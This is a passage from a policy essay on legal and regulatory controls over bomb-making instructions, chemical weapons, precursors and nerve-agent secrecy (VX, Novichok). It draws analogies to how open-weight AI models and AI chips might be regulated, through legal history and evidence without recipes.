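Austin's supporters told Common Dreams (2003) that someone else had written the material on explosives and uploaded it to free space on Austin's server, and Austin had only linked to it. But a news report reposted as HITB's *Anarchist Web Site Lands Man in Jail* (2003) says Austin admitted posting links so that people could build bombs and use them at demonstrations. The judge imposed a longer sentence than the prosecutor had recommended. *The U.S. Government Wanted 'To Make An Example Out of Me'* (Goodman, 2003) reported that after his release Austin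 could not associate with anyone who wanted to change the government "in any way".

Austin pleaded guilty, so no jury examined his intentions. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, put a copy of the same material online in protest. Prosecutors did not charge him, and the text remained available despite Austin's punishment.

There have been a few later cases. Jarrett Smith, who had distributed information about a bomb and napalm through social media, was sentenced to two and a half years (Western Journal, *Satanist Ex-Soldier Gets 2 1/2 Years in Federal Jail*). In Texas, Beau Merryman received 41 months after pleading guilty in 2021. The US attorney said in the Department of Justice announcement that the information could have caused immeasurable harm "if it was given to a dangerous individual", which suggests that it had not reached one.

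Prosecutors can also use other laws against people who publish bomb instructions. Samuel Baptiste, who posted instructions for people he believed were Islamic terrorists, pleaded guilty to attempting to provide material support to terrorists. He received 15 years in prison, according to the Associated Press' *Man gets 15 years in prison for posting bomb instructions* (2022).

TRAC, a research centre that collects data on federal prosecutions, lists only 12 prosecutions in the 2026 fiscal year under all of section 842, which also covers unlicensed dealing, unsafe storage and stolen explosives. It gives no separate figure for subsection (p).

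Paragraph (B) went almost unused for 26 years. The leading case is the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur* (2025). Arthur sold military-style manuals online, including some on explosives. After a fatal incident in June 2020 involving one of his customers, Joshua Blessed, the FBI searched Blessed's home and found 14 live pipe bombs identical to those in the manuals. The FBI then sent an informant, who told Arthur that federal agents were likely to come to his house and he wanted to be ready. Arthur spent three hours teaching the informant how to fortify the house with explosives.

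The charge under paragraph (B) covered only this private lesson, not the manuals Arthur had sold to the public. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 20 years for the lesson and another five for weapons offences. In December 2025 the appeals court upheld the law by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that teaching someone to make a bomb, knowing they plan to use it for a violent crime, is much like handing over the bomb, and that the speech is therefore part of the crime and has no First Amendment protection.

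Judge Roger Gregory dissented because the law punishes speakers for what their listeners intend. His example was a physics professor who receives a threatening letter from someone planning to attend a lecture on combustion. Even if a jury would never convict, the professor's safest choice would be to cancel the lecture. Fear of prosecution could grow if prosecutors used paragraph (B) more often, but the court had no evidence that anyone had stopped teaching because of it.

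### Section 58 and The Anarchist Cookbook

Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, even if nobody planned a crime. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that prosecutors must prove the defendant had control of a record likely to give a terrorist practical help, knew about the record, and knew what kind of information it contained (quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Jobe v. the United Kingdom*, 2011).

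Propaganda that only encourages terrorism does not count. Information of general use, such as a street map, does not count either, under a 2010 Court of Appeal ruling published by The National Archives.

A defendant who had a "reasonable excuse" is not guilty. In 2008 the Court of Appeal held that any purpose unconnected with terrorism was enough. The House of Lords rejected this the following year because it would excuse a burglar who had studied the Home Secretary's security system to steal her jewellery. A jury now has to decide whether the excuse was reasonable in the circumstances. The Lords said that a man who had found a terrorist manual on a train and was taking it to the police might have a reasonable excuse. A prisoner who had collected such information to annoy prison officers did not, according to Mental Health Law Online's *R v G; R v J* (2009).

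Pa Monde Jobe, one of the defendants in the 2009 case, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that nobody could predict what a jury would consider reasonable. The court rejected his complaint in 2011, reasoning that some uncertainty is inevitable until judges have interpreted a new offence. The House of Lords had pointed to another safeguard, which is that the Director of Public Prosecutions must approve every case.

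In 2019 Parliament extended the offence to viewing such material online, as Better Regulation's *Obtaining or viewing material over the internet* explains. The amended *Terrorism Act 2000* (2000) also lists journalism and academic research as reasonable excuses.

Several prosecutions have involved *The Anarchist Cookbook*, which has sold more than two million copies. Its author, William Powell, later wanted it to go out of print but did not own the copyright, and others have posted their own versions online. According to *R v Daniel Creagh* (Hill, 2018), a review by Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, prosecutors usually bring section 58 charges alongside others. In 2017, for instance, Roger Smith received two years for possessing the book, concurrent with his sentences for explosives offences.

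Joshua Walker's case was different because the book was the only basis for the charge. Walker had printed part of it at university for a role-playing game in which students acted out a terrorist crisis. The players burned their papers afterwards, but he forgot this one and left it in a drawer under his bed. Police found it after he returned from Syria, where he had joined a Kurdish militia fighting the Islamic State. Prosecutors accepted that he was not planning an attack, but argued that a radicalised person might have found his copy.

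The Intercept's *How the U.K. Prosecuted a Student on Terrorism Charges* (2017) reports that a government explosives expert with 25 years' experience could not name a terrorist case in which anyone had used the book. The American cases from the 1990s show that some bombers did read it. But the expert told the court that much of its information was freely available in books and academic literature, so removing Walker's copy would have made very little difference to a terrorist. The jury acquitted Walker in October 2017. In *Is your library criminal* (2017), his barrister, Bennathan, argued that the government had never meant the law for cases like this.

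Another jury acquitted Daniel Creagh in March 2018 over an online version of the book police had found on his phone. He said he had read it without realising that he had downloaded it. This explanation would be less useful today, because viewing the book online can now be an offence. Hill examined Creagh's case and concluded that section 58 was not defective.

### Drug recipes and chemical plants

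In 1999 Feinstein and Senator Orrin Hatch proposed a similar ban on drug information as part of a bill against methamphetamine. The ban would have punished people with up to ten years in prison for teaching or distributing information on making or using illegal drugs, if they intended it to help someone commit a federal crime or knew that the recipient planned to use it for one.

This ban would have covered much more than the bomb law because the crime did not have to be violent. For example, possessing cannabis was a federal crime, so a person who explained its medical use to a patient in California might have broken the law even though the state allowed it. Civil liberties groups objected, and Congress dropped the ban before passing much of the rest of the bill in 2000, including tighter limits on sales of the ingredients.

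Congress restricted some information about chemical plants. Under the Clean Air Act, about 15,000 sites had to tell the government what would happen in a worst-case accident, including how far a toxic cloud might spread and how many people lived within its reach. The Environmental Protection Agency had planned to put this information online so residents could learn about the dangers and press companies to reduce them. The FBI warned that terrorists could search it for the deadliest targets.

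A law passed in August 1999 temporarily exempted the worst-case scenarios from freedom-of-information requests, and regulations the following year put lasting limits on access. Members of the public can read the scenarios on paper in government reading rooms, where they can take notes but can't make photocopies. They can usually see the files for only ten sites a month, plus any in their own area.

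Most of this information was in government files and, unlike bomb recipes, not yet in wide circulation, so officials could still control access to it. The rules let residents learn about a local plant but make it slow to compile a national list of targets. They also make it harder for journalists and safety campaigners to compare plants across the country. Nobody has shown whether the restrictions prevented an attack, and a terrorist can still identify many large chemical plants from maps or by driving past them.

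### Prosecution, disruption and deterrence

The laws on instructions have sometimes let the police act before anyone was hurt. Arthur could have gone on teaching people who wanted to kill federal agents, but section 842(p) let prosecutors stop him without waiting for a student to plant a bomb. However, the FBI also found illegal explosives and firearms at his home, so he would probably have gone to prison anyway. Section 58 is similarly useful against someone who worries the police but has not done enough to be guilty of a more serious offence.

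There is less evidence of deterrence. Amazon was selling *The Anarchist Cookbook* in 2017, and the settlement over *Hit Man* stopped only the original publisher. The threat of prosecution may have kept some people from writing new manuals or teaching strangers, but nobody can measure how many. Nobody has compared bombings before and after 1999 in a way that separates the effect of section 842(p) from changes in policing, terrorism and access to explosives.

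The laws have also harmed people who were not planning violence. Walker waited months for a trial that could have ended in a ten-year sentence. A student who took part in the game told the court she had not known Britain still had restricted documents.

### Intent rules and published models

Section 842(p) would seldom apply to a developer who releases an open-weight model. Under paragraph (A), prosecutors would have to prove that the developer wanted somebody to use the model for a violent crime. Under paragraph (B), they would have to prove that the developer knew a particular recipient planned to do so. In Arthur's case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit gave the example of a man who sends a bomb-making book to ten people and later learns that one of them plans to use it for a violent crime. He has not broken the law, because he did not know of the plan when he sent the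 book. By the same reasoning, a developer would not become guilty by learning of a plot after the plotter had downloaded the model.

It is also unclear whether weights count as information about explosives. The law covers information that is only "in part" about explosives, which Gregory thought could include a physics lecture. On that reading, a general-purpose model might be covered too, but prosecutors would still have to prove intent or knowledge.

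The law fits some misuse of models better. If someone trained a model on bomb manuals and offered it to extremists for use in attacks, the offer could be evidence of intent. A person who used any model to produce instructions and sent them to a friend who was planning a bombing could be guilty under paragraph (B), just as if the instructions had come from a book. But someone who runs an open-weight model alone and shares nothing has not taught or distributed anything. The police would have to rely on other laws, such as those against making explosives, and might have no way to learn of a planned attack in time.

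A developer that offers only hosted access may learn of a user's plans before the model responds. If its staff knew that a customer was planning a bombing and still let the model provide instructions for building the device, their position would be closer to Arthur's than to a publisher's. No court has decided such a case.

In Britain, someone who saved a model's bomb-making instructions could be guilty under section 58 without sending them to anyone, and since 2019 reading them on a website could be enough. Possessing the weights of an ordinary chatbot would probably not be an offence, because the chatbot is useful to people generally, but a court might decide otherwise about a model built specifically to help with bombs.

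## Chemical weapons and precursor controls: restricting materials instead of knowledge

Someone with instructions for a bomb or a poison gas still needs the ingredients, and governments have generally found it easier to control chemicals than knowledge of chemistry. The main treaty on the subject, the Chemical Weapons Convention, mainly regulates factories, stockpiles and shipments, and restricts hardly any knowledge.

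### A ban defined by purpose

The convention took effect on 29 April 1997. Its members may not develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they own. The drafters defined a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose, because industry needs many of the poisons that a simple list would have banned. The Australia Group's *Fighting the spread of chemical and biological weapons* (2007) explains that the definition covers any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on the body. Owning such a chemical is legal only for a permitted purpose, such as manufacturing, farming, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and only in a quantity that fits that purpose.

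A waterworks can therefore keep chlorine to disinfect water, but Syrian forces used a chemical weapon when they dropped chlorine from helicopters during the country's civil war. The definition also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, so it does not go out of date, unlike the American limits on encryption keys.

But inspectors can't see what a chemical is meant for, so the treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine what governments must report. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a model United Nations conference, describes Schedule 1 chemicals as toxic, with little or no peaceful use.

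| Schedule | Chemicals | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons agents with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin | A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses | Countries declare plants above set quantities and admit inspectors; members may not export to non-members |
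| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas that now goes into plastics | Countries declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year; exports to non-members need an assurance about their use |

Members can add to the schedules, as they did in 2019 with the Novichok nerve agents. Each government reports its plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check the reports against the equipment and records on site. Governments must also declare some large plants that make unlisted chemicals, because these plants might be able to switch to making weapons.

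The OPCW's outline of the treaty also describes challenge inspections, in which one member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the secrecy orders that American officials imposed on inventors. Article XI gives members a right to the "fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and scientific information for permitted purposes. A university can study how nerve agents affect the body and publish its findings, which doctors need to treat victims. Governments can still classify their own weapons research.

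The United States destroyed the last rocket in the last declared stockpile in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, according to India's treaty authority, NACWC. By NACWC's count, eight countries had declared and destroyed 72,304 tonnes since 1997. Chemistry World reported that the treaty had 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed it, and Israel had signed but not ratified it. The toxicologist Alastair Hay told the magazine that at least two of these four countries might have sizeable stockpiles. He also said that inspections of industry would have to continue because they were the main reassurance that countries were not making new weapons.

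These figures cover only the stockpiles that governments declared. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. The treaty also had an easier task than a ban on something millions of people want, such as encryption or AI models, because many governments gave up little of military value. Armies can protect their soldiers against gas with masks and suits, and old chemical shells are dangerous to store.

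### The Australia Group and the export of know-how

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, after buying some of the chemicals and equipment from Western companies. In 1985 Australia brought exporting countries together to prevent such sales, forming the Australia Group, which now has more than 40 participants. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (2025) describes the group as an informal body whose lists have become the de facto international standard for export controls on chemical and biological weapons and related dual-use goods. Other countries can adopt the lists without joining, as Kazakhstan did in 2015, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*.

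Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), a government refuses an export if it judges that the buyer intends to make weapons or that there is a significant risk of diversion. Even an unlisted item needs permission if officials tell the exporter that the item may be for a weapons programme. American law has a similar mechanism, the is-informed letter. If one participant has refused a sale, another must consult it before approving an essentially identical sale to the same customer. American controls on encryption had been weakened because buyers could get similar products from other countries. The consultation rule reduces this problem, but only among participants.

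The lists cover software and technology as well as chemicals and equipment. Since 2002 the group has also controlled intangible transfers, such as sending a design by email or giving technical advice by telephone. These controls are the regime's main restriction on knowledge. An engineer who sends a foreign customer unpublished plans for controlled equipment may need a licence, even if no equipment leaves the country.

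Australia's controls on technology have broad exclusions. They do not apply to information in the public domain, fundamental research or the minimum information required for a patent application, according to guidance for researchers from the University of New South Wales (2022). The controls therefore mostly cover commercial know-how, which companies already have reasons to keep secret. This makes them easier to enforce than a rule that forbids scientists to publish work they want to share.

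Australia also made it an offence to publish controlled technology, but in 2015 it limited the offence to military technology, according to the legal reference site AustLII. A researcher could therefore need a permit to email dual-use technology to one person abroad but generally not to publish it. The American exemption for published software could create the same inconsistency for model weights.

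SIPRI reports that the group faces renewed criticism and that the spread of the chemical and biotechnology industries is straining it. Some developing countries have long complained that rich exporters use the group to withhold technology that Article XI entitles them to. The group's guidelines say they are not meant to impede legitimate trade, but the exporting government alone decides which trade is legitimate.

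### What happened when methamphetamine precursors became scarce

Chemical attacks are too rare for anyone to measure whether a precursor rule has prevented them. Illegal drugs provide better evidence, because the police and hospitals continually record prices, purity and the number of people who need treatment. Methamphetamine was also a promising target for precursor controls. Its main precursors, ingredients in some cold medicines, require a complex industrial process, so only a few large factories make them.

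In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of these precursors. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared the market before and after:

| Measure | Change after the disruption |
|---|---|
| Price | Tripled, then returned to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 per cent |
| Hospital admissions involving amphetamines | Fell by 50 per cent |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35 per cent |
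| Methamphetamine use among people under arrest | Fell by 55 per cent |

Methamphetamine purity and admissions returned to near their earlier levels within 18 months. Felony arrests for the drug halved for a time, but the researchers found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The government had reduced drug use for between a few months and a year and a half, which greatly benefited the people who stayed out of hospital.

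Illegal drug makers repeatedly switched to sources that the law did not yet cover. A 1988 law regulated the precursors as bulk powder but not as finished medicines, and later laws tightened the rules on tablets while exempting some packaging. By 2004 many American laboratories were using ordinary cold remedies, so 35 states limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the products out of reach. Most of those states also required identification.

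Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, could compare changes in states that had just adopted a law with changes over the same months in states that had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of national trends. They found that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent. Most of the laboratories that closed were small, and the economists estimated that domestic production fell by about 25 per cent.

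But the price of the drug did not rise, and positive drug tests at workplaces and in hospitals did not fall significantly. Users could apparently get methamphetamine elsewhere, and US officials reported rising imports from Mexico at about the time of the laws. Closing home laboratories was still worthwhile because they produce toxic waste and endanger the people nearby, though the restrictions also inconvenienced people with colds.

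A Czech study, *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, also found that precursor rules did not necessarily shrink the market. According to the study, such rules may help organised crime take over where many small producers supply a drug.

The long-term results of precursor controls in the United States are discouraging. Caulkins (2025), in *Comment to the United States Sentencing Commission Public Hearing on Methamphetamine*, cited an average purity of 91 per cent for methamphetamine among street dealers and a price of about $46 a gram, roughly half that of cocaine. Officials elsewhere are still trying to keep up with new substitutes. In 2026 the European Union added nine more drug precursors to its controls, according to ISSUP's *EU controls nine drug precursors following first EUDA assessments*.

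### Europe's rules on explosives precursors

Many ingredients of home-made explosives are also in household products, so European officials could not confine them to a few factories. From September 2014 the European Union banned the sale of certain chemicals above set concentrations to the general public. Member states could instead let people buy them with a licence or, for a few substances, if the seller recorded the purchase. Businesses that needed the chemicals for their work could still buy them, but sellers had to report suspicious transactions.

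The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) found that fewer of these chemicals were on the market. Twelve national authorities, 70 per cent of those that reported on the question, said availability to the public had clearly fallen. One country with frequent attempts at misuse had a third fewer police cases involving the chemicals each year.

The public seems to have given up the restricted chemicals easily. Fewer than 1,000 people across the EU had applied for a licence, and fewer than 500 had received one. Suppliers reported no significant losses, partly because weaker solutions or other products worked just as well for most household jobs.

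The seller's judgement mattered more than the ban in a 2015 case in Germany, where a shop reported a suspicious purchase and helped the police stop a planned attack on a cycle race in Frankfurt. The buyer had reportedly used a false identity.

Yet attacks with explosives and deaths from them increased after 2013. The Commission counted at least 195 deaths between November 2015 and May 2017 in attacks involving home-made explosives, although much of that total comes from Paris, where gunmen shot most of the victims. Some attackers bought their chemicals legally, and some pretended to be professional users. Recording buyers' names did little to deter people who expected to die in the attack, and the police often saw the records only afterwards.

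The Commission nevertheless called the rules a key factor in preventing attacks. It had no comparison group like the American states, and it was evaluating its own policy during a wave of terrorism that had other causes. Good evidence shows that the rules reduced access and led to useful reports, but nobody knows how many attacks they prevented.

Stricter rules have applied since February 2021. Before issuing a licence, governments must now carry out security screening, including a criminal background check, according to EUbusiness. Parltrack's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* adds that online marketplaces must also report suspicious transactions. The European Commission has since consulted the public for an evaluation of the new rules. In 2022 Europol, the EU's police agency, still described home-made explosives as the preferred weapon of jihadist terrorists, as quoted in a later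 Commission report.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the limits of a recipe

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows what a group can do when it has the scientific literature and can buy the materials. It made the nerve agent sarin and released it in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the cult's chemical and biological programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*. Their publisher, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2011), said they had interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult.

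Aum Shinrikyo had advantages that few terrorist groups have had. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, roughly two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, had trained scientists on its staff, and kept trying for years despite repeated failures.

The biological programme hurt nobody, as far as anyone knows. The cult produced an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin, and sprayed some of it near American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament. One member fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. A later attempt with anthrax also failed. The cult probably never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium.

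The cult's chemists were more successful than its biologists. The two sarin attacks killed 20 people, and Lawfare puts the number injured in Tokyo alone at 6,252. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig attributes the difference to the kind of skill each programme needed. Growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", and the head of the biological programme had studied viruses. With chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". The study also found that the cult could easily buy the chemicals and equipment it needed on the open market.

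This suggests that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier in chemistry than in biology. But Danzig was talking about people with training, who had learned much of that practical skill at university, so the cult's success is weak evidence that a novice could have done the same with the same documents. Even the trained staff had trouble with production. The cult's plant for making sarin by the tonne never worked as planned, and the sarin used in Tokyo was impure, which probably kept the number of deaths down.

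Many of the difficulties had nothing to do with chemistry or biology. Leaders exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. The study called the police "remarkably lax", but occasional police interventions made the cult shelve its programmes several times. In 1990, after the police arrested three leaders over a land purchase, the cult feared a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Neighbours complained about the anthrax spraying in 1993, and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo attack.

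Generalising from one cult is risky. Bleek notes that the biological programme had so many weaknesses that fixing one probably wouldn't have saved it, so we can't tell which mattered most. A better-chosen biologist might have solved several of them at once. The former members were describing events from more than a decade earlier, and some were on death row. We also don't know how many other groups considered chemical weapons and gave up early, so we can't estimate how strong the barriers are.

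We also can't judge from this case how well today's controls on materials would have worked, since the cult faced few of them. But the case does show why they are useful. Aum already had people who could follow the literature, so restricting the literature would have done little to stop the cult, while a supplier who questioned its orders might have stopped it.

### Scarcity, records and sellers

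Controls on materials work partly because makers use up the material and have to buy more for every batch. A supplier who starts refusing to sell can therefore halt production, even after years of sales. In 1995, a supply cutoff happened quickly enough to triple the price of methamphetamine.

Trade in physical goods also leaves records. If a factory declares that it bought 50 tonnes of a chemical and used 40, an inspector can ask to see the other ten. Many sellers are established companies that would lose legitimate business if they broke the rules, so a government can make them check customers and report unusual orders.

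All three features weaken when there are many sources. The 1995 disruption worked because few suppliers mattered, but the shop rules a decade later did not reduce drug use because users could turn to imports. The European rules had to cover thousands of shops, and some owners did not know they were selling explosives precursors.

### Chips and hosting as the counterpart

Training an advanced AI model comes closest to this kind of industrial production. It takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity and are hard to hide. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China about 15 per cent.

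Smugglers evade the American export controls on these chips, as they do other controls. The same paper describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before US prosecutors broke it up in 2025. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are also becoming less of a chokepoint because developers are learning to do more with less computing power. Its example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive open-weight model despite the controls.

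Chips also last much longer than precursors, so a laboratory that stockpiled chips before a ban can train models on them for years. And a seller can tell little about a buyer's purpose from an order, because the same chip can run a weather forecast, a medical study or a program that attacks computer networks.

The developer of a hosted model is in a similar position to the German shop, but usually knows far more about a customer's intentions than a shopkeeper would. A company that only rents out chips can check who is paying, but it may not be able to see what they are running.

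Chatham House proposes controlling several of these points together: the computing power for training, the queries that people can put to a model, and cloud access to advanced systems. Evading all three would be harder than evading one. However, controlling queries requires someone other than the user to run the model, and an open-weight release lets users run it themselves.

### When the model fits on a laptop

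The hardware a model needs depends largely on its size. The memory for the weights, in bytes, is the number of weights multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each needs 16 gigabytes. If users round the weights to 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality, the model needs only 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. A model with a trillion weights needs 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits, so running it at a useful speed takes several specialised chips.

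Comparing computers to chemical precursors is therefore reasonable for the largest open-weight models but not for small ones. Hundreds of millions of people already own a computer that can run a small model, and because use doesn't consume a computer as it does a precursor, they can keep running the model without any seller knowing.

The size of model needed for a given task also keeps falling. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites a Stanford report that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Chemistry has no equivalent, because the reaction sets a minimum amount of precursor for each gram of product. A rule based on hardware may therefore only delay access to a particular capability, even if officials enforce it perfectly.

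The same paper proposes building controls into chips so that others can verify what kind of work the chips are doing. This would restore some of the traceability that chemical inspectors rely on. But replacing the chips already in use would take years, and governments would have to decide how closely to monitor people's own computers.

Existing controls on materials for chemical weapons and bombs still apply whether or not governments restrict model weights. A person who gets instructions from a model on a laptop has to buy the same materials as someone who got them from a library, and a seller can still refuse the sale or call the police. Governments can strengthen those checks without deciding who may download a model. They can't rely on similar checks to stop cyberattacks, which need only a computer, a network connection and a vulnerable target.

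## Secret nerve-agent formulas: VX and Novichok

Governments have sometimes tried to keep the chemistry itself secret, especially for nerve agents, the deadliest chemical weapons. Britain and the United States classified the agent VX, then released its formula in 1971, partly to help negotiate a ban. The Soviet Union hid a later group of agents, the Novichoks, and Western governments that found out about them also kept them secret. VX was on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists from the start, but the Novichoks were added only in 2020, two years after one of them killed a woman in England.

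### VX and the 1962 patent application

A British industrial scientist discovered the basic compound behind VX in the early 1950s while looking for pesticides, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The compound was too deadly to sell. Britain shared the formula with the United States later that decade, and full-scale American production began in 1961.

In June 1962 the British government applied for a patent on a better way of making the class of compounds that includes VX. Patents are normally public, but the Patent Office kept this application secret at the War Office's request, as a defence minister, William Rodgers, told Parliament (Hansard, 1975). The Western countries concerned agreed to declassify VX in 1971. In 1973 the Ministry of Defence saw no reason to keep the application secret either, and it became public in February 1974.

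By January 1975 members of Parliament were asking why the government had taken a nerve gas off the secret list. Rodgers replied that Britain had never patented VX, only improvements to the manufacturing process (Hansard, 1975). But a process can be more useful than a formula to someone who wants to make a chemical. Rodgers was also considering whether to classify the information again.

Officials did try to withdraw some of this information. A trade minister told Parliament that the British specifications for the most recently patented of the dangerous chemicals then in the news had not been freely available since 1975 (Hansard, 1978). The British Library had also withdrawn the foreign equivalents, and the Patent Office had written to other libraries that held them. But British officials had no authority over libraries abroad or over anyone who had already made a copy.

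Later attacks are hard to trace to the patent. Aum Shinrikyo used VX in several assassination attempts in 1994 and 1995, killing one person. The formula had been public for over twenty years by then, which probably helped the cult's chemists, but it is unknown whether they saw the British patent. In 2017, attackers used VX to kill Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at a Malaysian airport. The United States blamed the North Korean government, which has its own weapons chemists and is unlikely to have depended on the patent.

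### Vil Mirzayanov and the Soviet programme

Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", is a loose name for several families of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed from the 1970s in a secret programme called Foliant. According to McLeish's *The Skripal case*, Western defence officials later suspected that the programme's aims included evading Western detectors and the coming treaty's controls.

Vil Mirzayanov, an analytical chemist in the Novichok programme, first wrote about it in a Moscow newspaper in October 1991. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published a fuller article in *Moscow News*. They revealed that Russia had a new class of nerve agent but did not print its chemical structure. The authorities arrested Mirzayanov that October and charged him with disclosing state secrets, then abandoned the case in March 1994, after a closed trial had begun. The prosecution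 was awkward for Russia because it implied that the programme was real. Russia still denies having developed the agents.

Mirzayanov emigrated to the United States and in 2008 published a memoir, *State Secrets*, which included the agents' chemical structures. For the sixteen years before that, people outside government could read that the agents existed but could not learn what they were.

### Why Western governments kept quiet

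Western governments knew about the Novichoks by the 1990s but did not try to add them to the treaty. According to Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, governments feared exposing their intelligence sources and did not want to advertise a new class of weapon. The United States classified the agents as top secret. Stone, in *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals* (excerpts from a 2019 *Science* article), adds that officials worried that having to regulate the ingredients could hamper the chemical industry and give enemies clues.

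Keeping a nerve agent secret conflicts with controlling the materials used to make it. A government that wants chemical companies to report suspicious orders has to tell them which chemicals to watch, but a public list of those chemicals also helps anyone trying to make the weapon. By keeping the Novichoks secret, governments gave up some of the precursor controls they relied on for other agents.

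Even after Mirzayanov's book came out, the US State Department (2009) told its delegates to the Australia Group, the countries that coordinate chemical export controls, to avoid any substantive discussion of the book or of "Fourth Generation Agents", another name for the Novichoks. The instruction appears in a leaked cable.

Anyone could buy the book by then, so silence could no longer keep its contents secret, only leave readers unsure whether to believe them. Other publications printed different structures, and Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, found that nobody outside government could verify which, if any, were right. Having to choose among conflicting accounts may have discouraged a would-be poisoner.

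The secrecy caused trouble for the scientists who advised the OPCW, the treaty's inspection body. Their board considered the Novichoks in 2011. Its chair, Mogl, told member states in *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2013) that the board had "insufficient information to comment on the existence or properties" of the agents, although some of those states knew much more than the board did.

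The board did not ask for changes to the treaty's lists, because the general ban already covered unlisted poisons. But Mogl warned that inspectors might miss an unlisted weapon if their reference database included only listed chemicals. He also recommended preparing for an attack in which investigators found no listed chemical.

### Salisbury and what doctors knew

On 4 March 2018 a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. A police officer who responded also fell ill. On 30 June the contents of a discarded perfume bottle poisoned Dawn Sturgess and Charlie Rowley in nearby Amesbury, and Sturgess died on 8 July. A public inquiry concluded that Russian military intelligence had carried out the Salisbury attack and that President Putin had authorised it (Serjeants' Inn Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry*, 2025).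 It also found that the agent had been made in Russia and that both poisonings probably involved the same batch (Chemistry World's *Public inquiry into death of Dawn Sturgess from Novichok poisoning concludes*).

Britain's military laboratory at Porton Down was well prepared. Police announced within three days that the poison was a nerve agent, and on 12 March the prime minister told Parliament that it was a Novichok. Laboratories working for the OPCW then confirmed the chemical's identity, but Britain had already told the organisation what it had found.

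People without access to secret research had much less information. Kelle found no verifiable public data from before the attack on how to treat Novichok poisoning, what equipment would protect against it or how to detect it. One laboratory in the OPCW's network had published data in 2016 that could help identify a single related compound. According to a neurotoxicologist's account in Medical Xpress (2018), what little clinical evidence existed came from two Russian chemists, one who had defected and one who had accidentally poisoned himself and later died. In May 2018 the OPCW's director-general had to ask member governments for whatever they knew.

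It is much less clear that this ignorance harmed the patients. Novichoks attack the same enzyme as older nerve agents, so doctors could start with the established treatment. Everyone except Sturgess survived. Coast FM reported that Lord Hughes, who led the inquiry, found that only specialist medics had needed training before such an unexpected attack. But he thought the training given after Salisbury should have reached more people. The ambulance service's lawyers, Bevan Brittan, say that one shortcoming he identified made no difference to the treatment of Sturgess or Rowley.

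However, a 2022 medical review, *Selected Political Criminal Poisonings in the Years 1978–2020*, argued that the data were so closely guarded that doctors could not tailor diagnosis and treatment to these poisons, leaving patients at high risk of death. This is an expert judgement about future cases, and nobody has identified a patient who died because a government withheld a formula.

Mirzayanov's disclosures also helped both sides in the argument over who was responsible for the Salisbury poisoning. Britain's case rested partly on its knowledge that Russia had made Novichoks before, and his account gave the public an independent reason to believe that. Russia used the published material to defend itself. McLeish quotes a Russian defence ministry expert who told the OPCW that any modern laboratory with the right equipment and staff could make such substances. The inquiry's findings make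 this a weak defence, but publication had made the denial easier to make.

### Adding the agents to the treaty

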